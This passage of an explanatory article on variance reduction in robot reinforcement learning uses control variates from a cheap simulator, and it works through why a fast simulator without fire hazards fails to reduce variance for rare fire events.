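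On the Franka arm, the correlation was only about 0.17 when the team compared individual steps, because the robot grasped the cube at different times in simulation and reality. It rose to about 0.6 when they compared whole episodes. According to the formula, a correlation of 0.6 reduces the variance by 36%, and one of 0.17 reduces it by 3%.

A simpler adaptation to PPO failed. With little data, the estimate of $\alpha$ can be so poor that the correction adds noise. In versions without safeguards, the variance increased in most rounds of training, sometimes more than a thousandfold. The final method therefore drops the correction when the correlation isn't clearly different from zero or when the measured variance doesn't fall. It also often restarts the paired cheap episodes from recorded states to keep them similar to the detailed ones. These restarts can make the paired episodes' average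 differ from that of the other cheap episodes, which can bias training.

### When towels can't burn in the cheap simulator

None of these experiments tested a rare safety event. Tallavajhula and colleagues measured unloading rates, and Khairy and Balaprakash used artificial test problems and a search for neural network designs. The other three papers measured how well robots ran, walked or picked up a cube. But the variance formula predicts how a control variate would perform on a rare hazard.

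Suppose the cheap simulator reproduces every bump perfectly, but towels in it can't burn. If $B$ is the cost of bumps in an episode and $F$ the cost of fires, and the two are independent, then $W = B + F$ and $Z = B$. The squared correlation is

$$\rho^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(B)}{\text{Var}(B) + \text{Var}(F)}.$$

If the bump penalty has a standard deviation of 5, its variance is 25. A fire penalty of 10,000 that occurs in 1 of 100,000 episodes has a variance of about 1,000. Then $\rho^2$ is about 0.024, so the correction removes only 2.4% of the variance, all of it from bumps. If the designer tracks fires separately, the correction doesn't reduce the variance for this most important hazard, because the fast simulator's fire penalty is always zero and has no covariance with the true one.

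The estimate is still correct on average, because a fire in the detailed simulator counts in full. But 1,000 detailed episodes have a 99% chance of containing no fire. In that case the two simulators' results match perfectly, and the estimate looks extremely precise even though it leaves out fires. Checking the correlation wouldn't reveal the problem, because the measured value would be 1.

Adding a simple fire rule to the cheap simulator helps only if the rule is fairly precise. Suppose towels burn in a fraction $p$ of detailed episodes, and the rule flags a fraction $q$ of the paired cheap ones, including every episode with a fire. When both fractions are small,

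$$\rho^2 \approx \frac{p}{q}.$$

If the rule flags twice as many episodes as end in a fire, using it as a control variate halves the variance of the estimated fire rate. If it flags ten times as many, the variance falls by only 10%. A rule that flags every towel within 86 centimetres of a lit burner could keep a robot safe, but it would probably flag far too many episodes to reduce the variance much.

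Such a rule could still save computing time if it never misses a fire, because the developer could run millions of episodes in a fast simulator and replay only the flagged ones in the detailed simulator.
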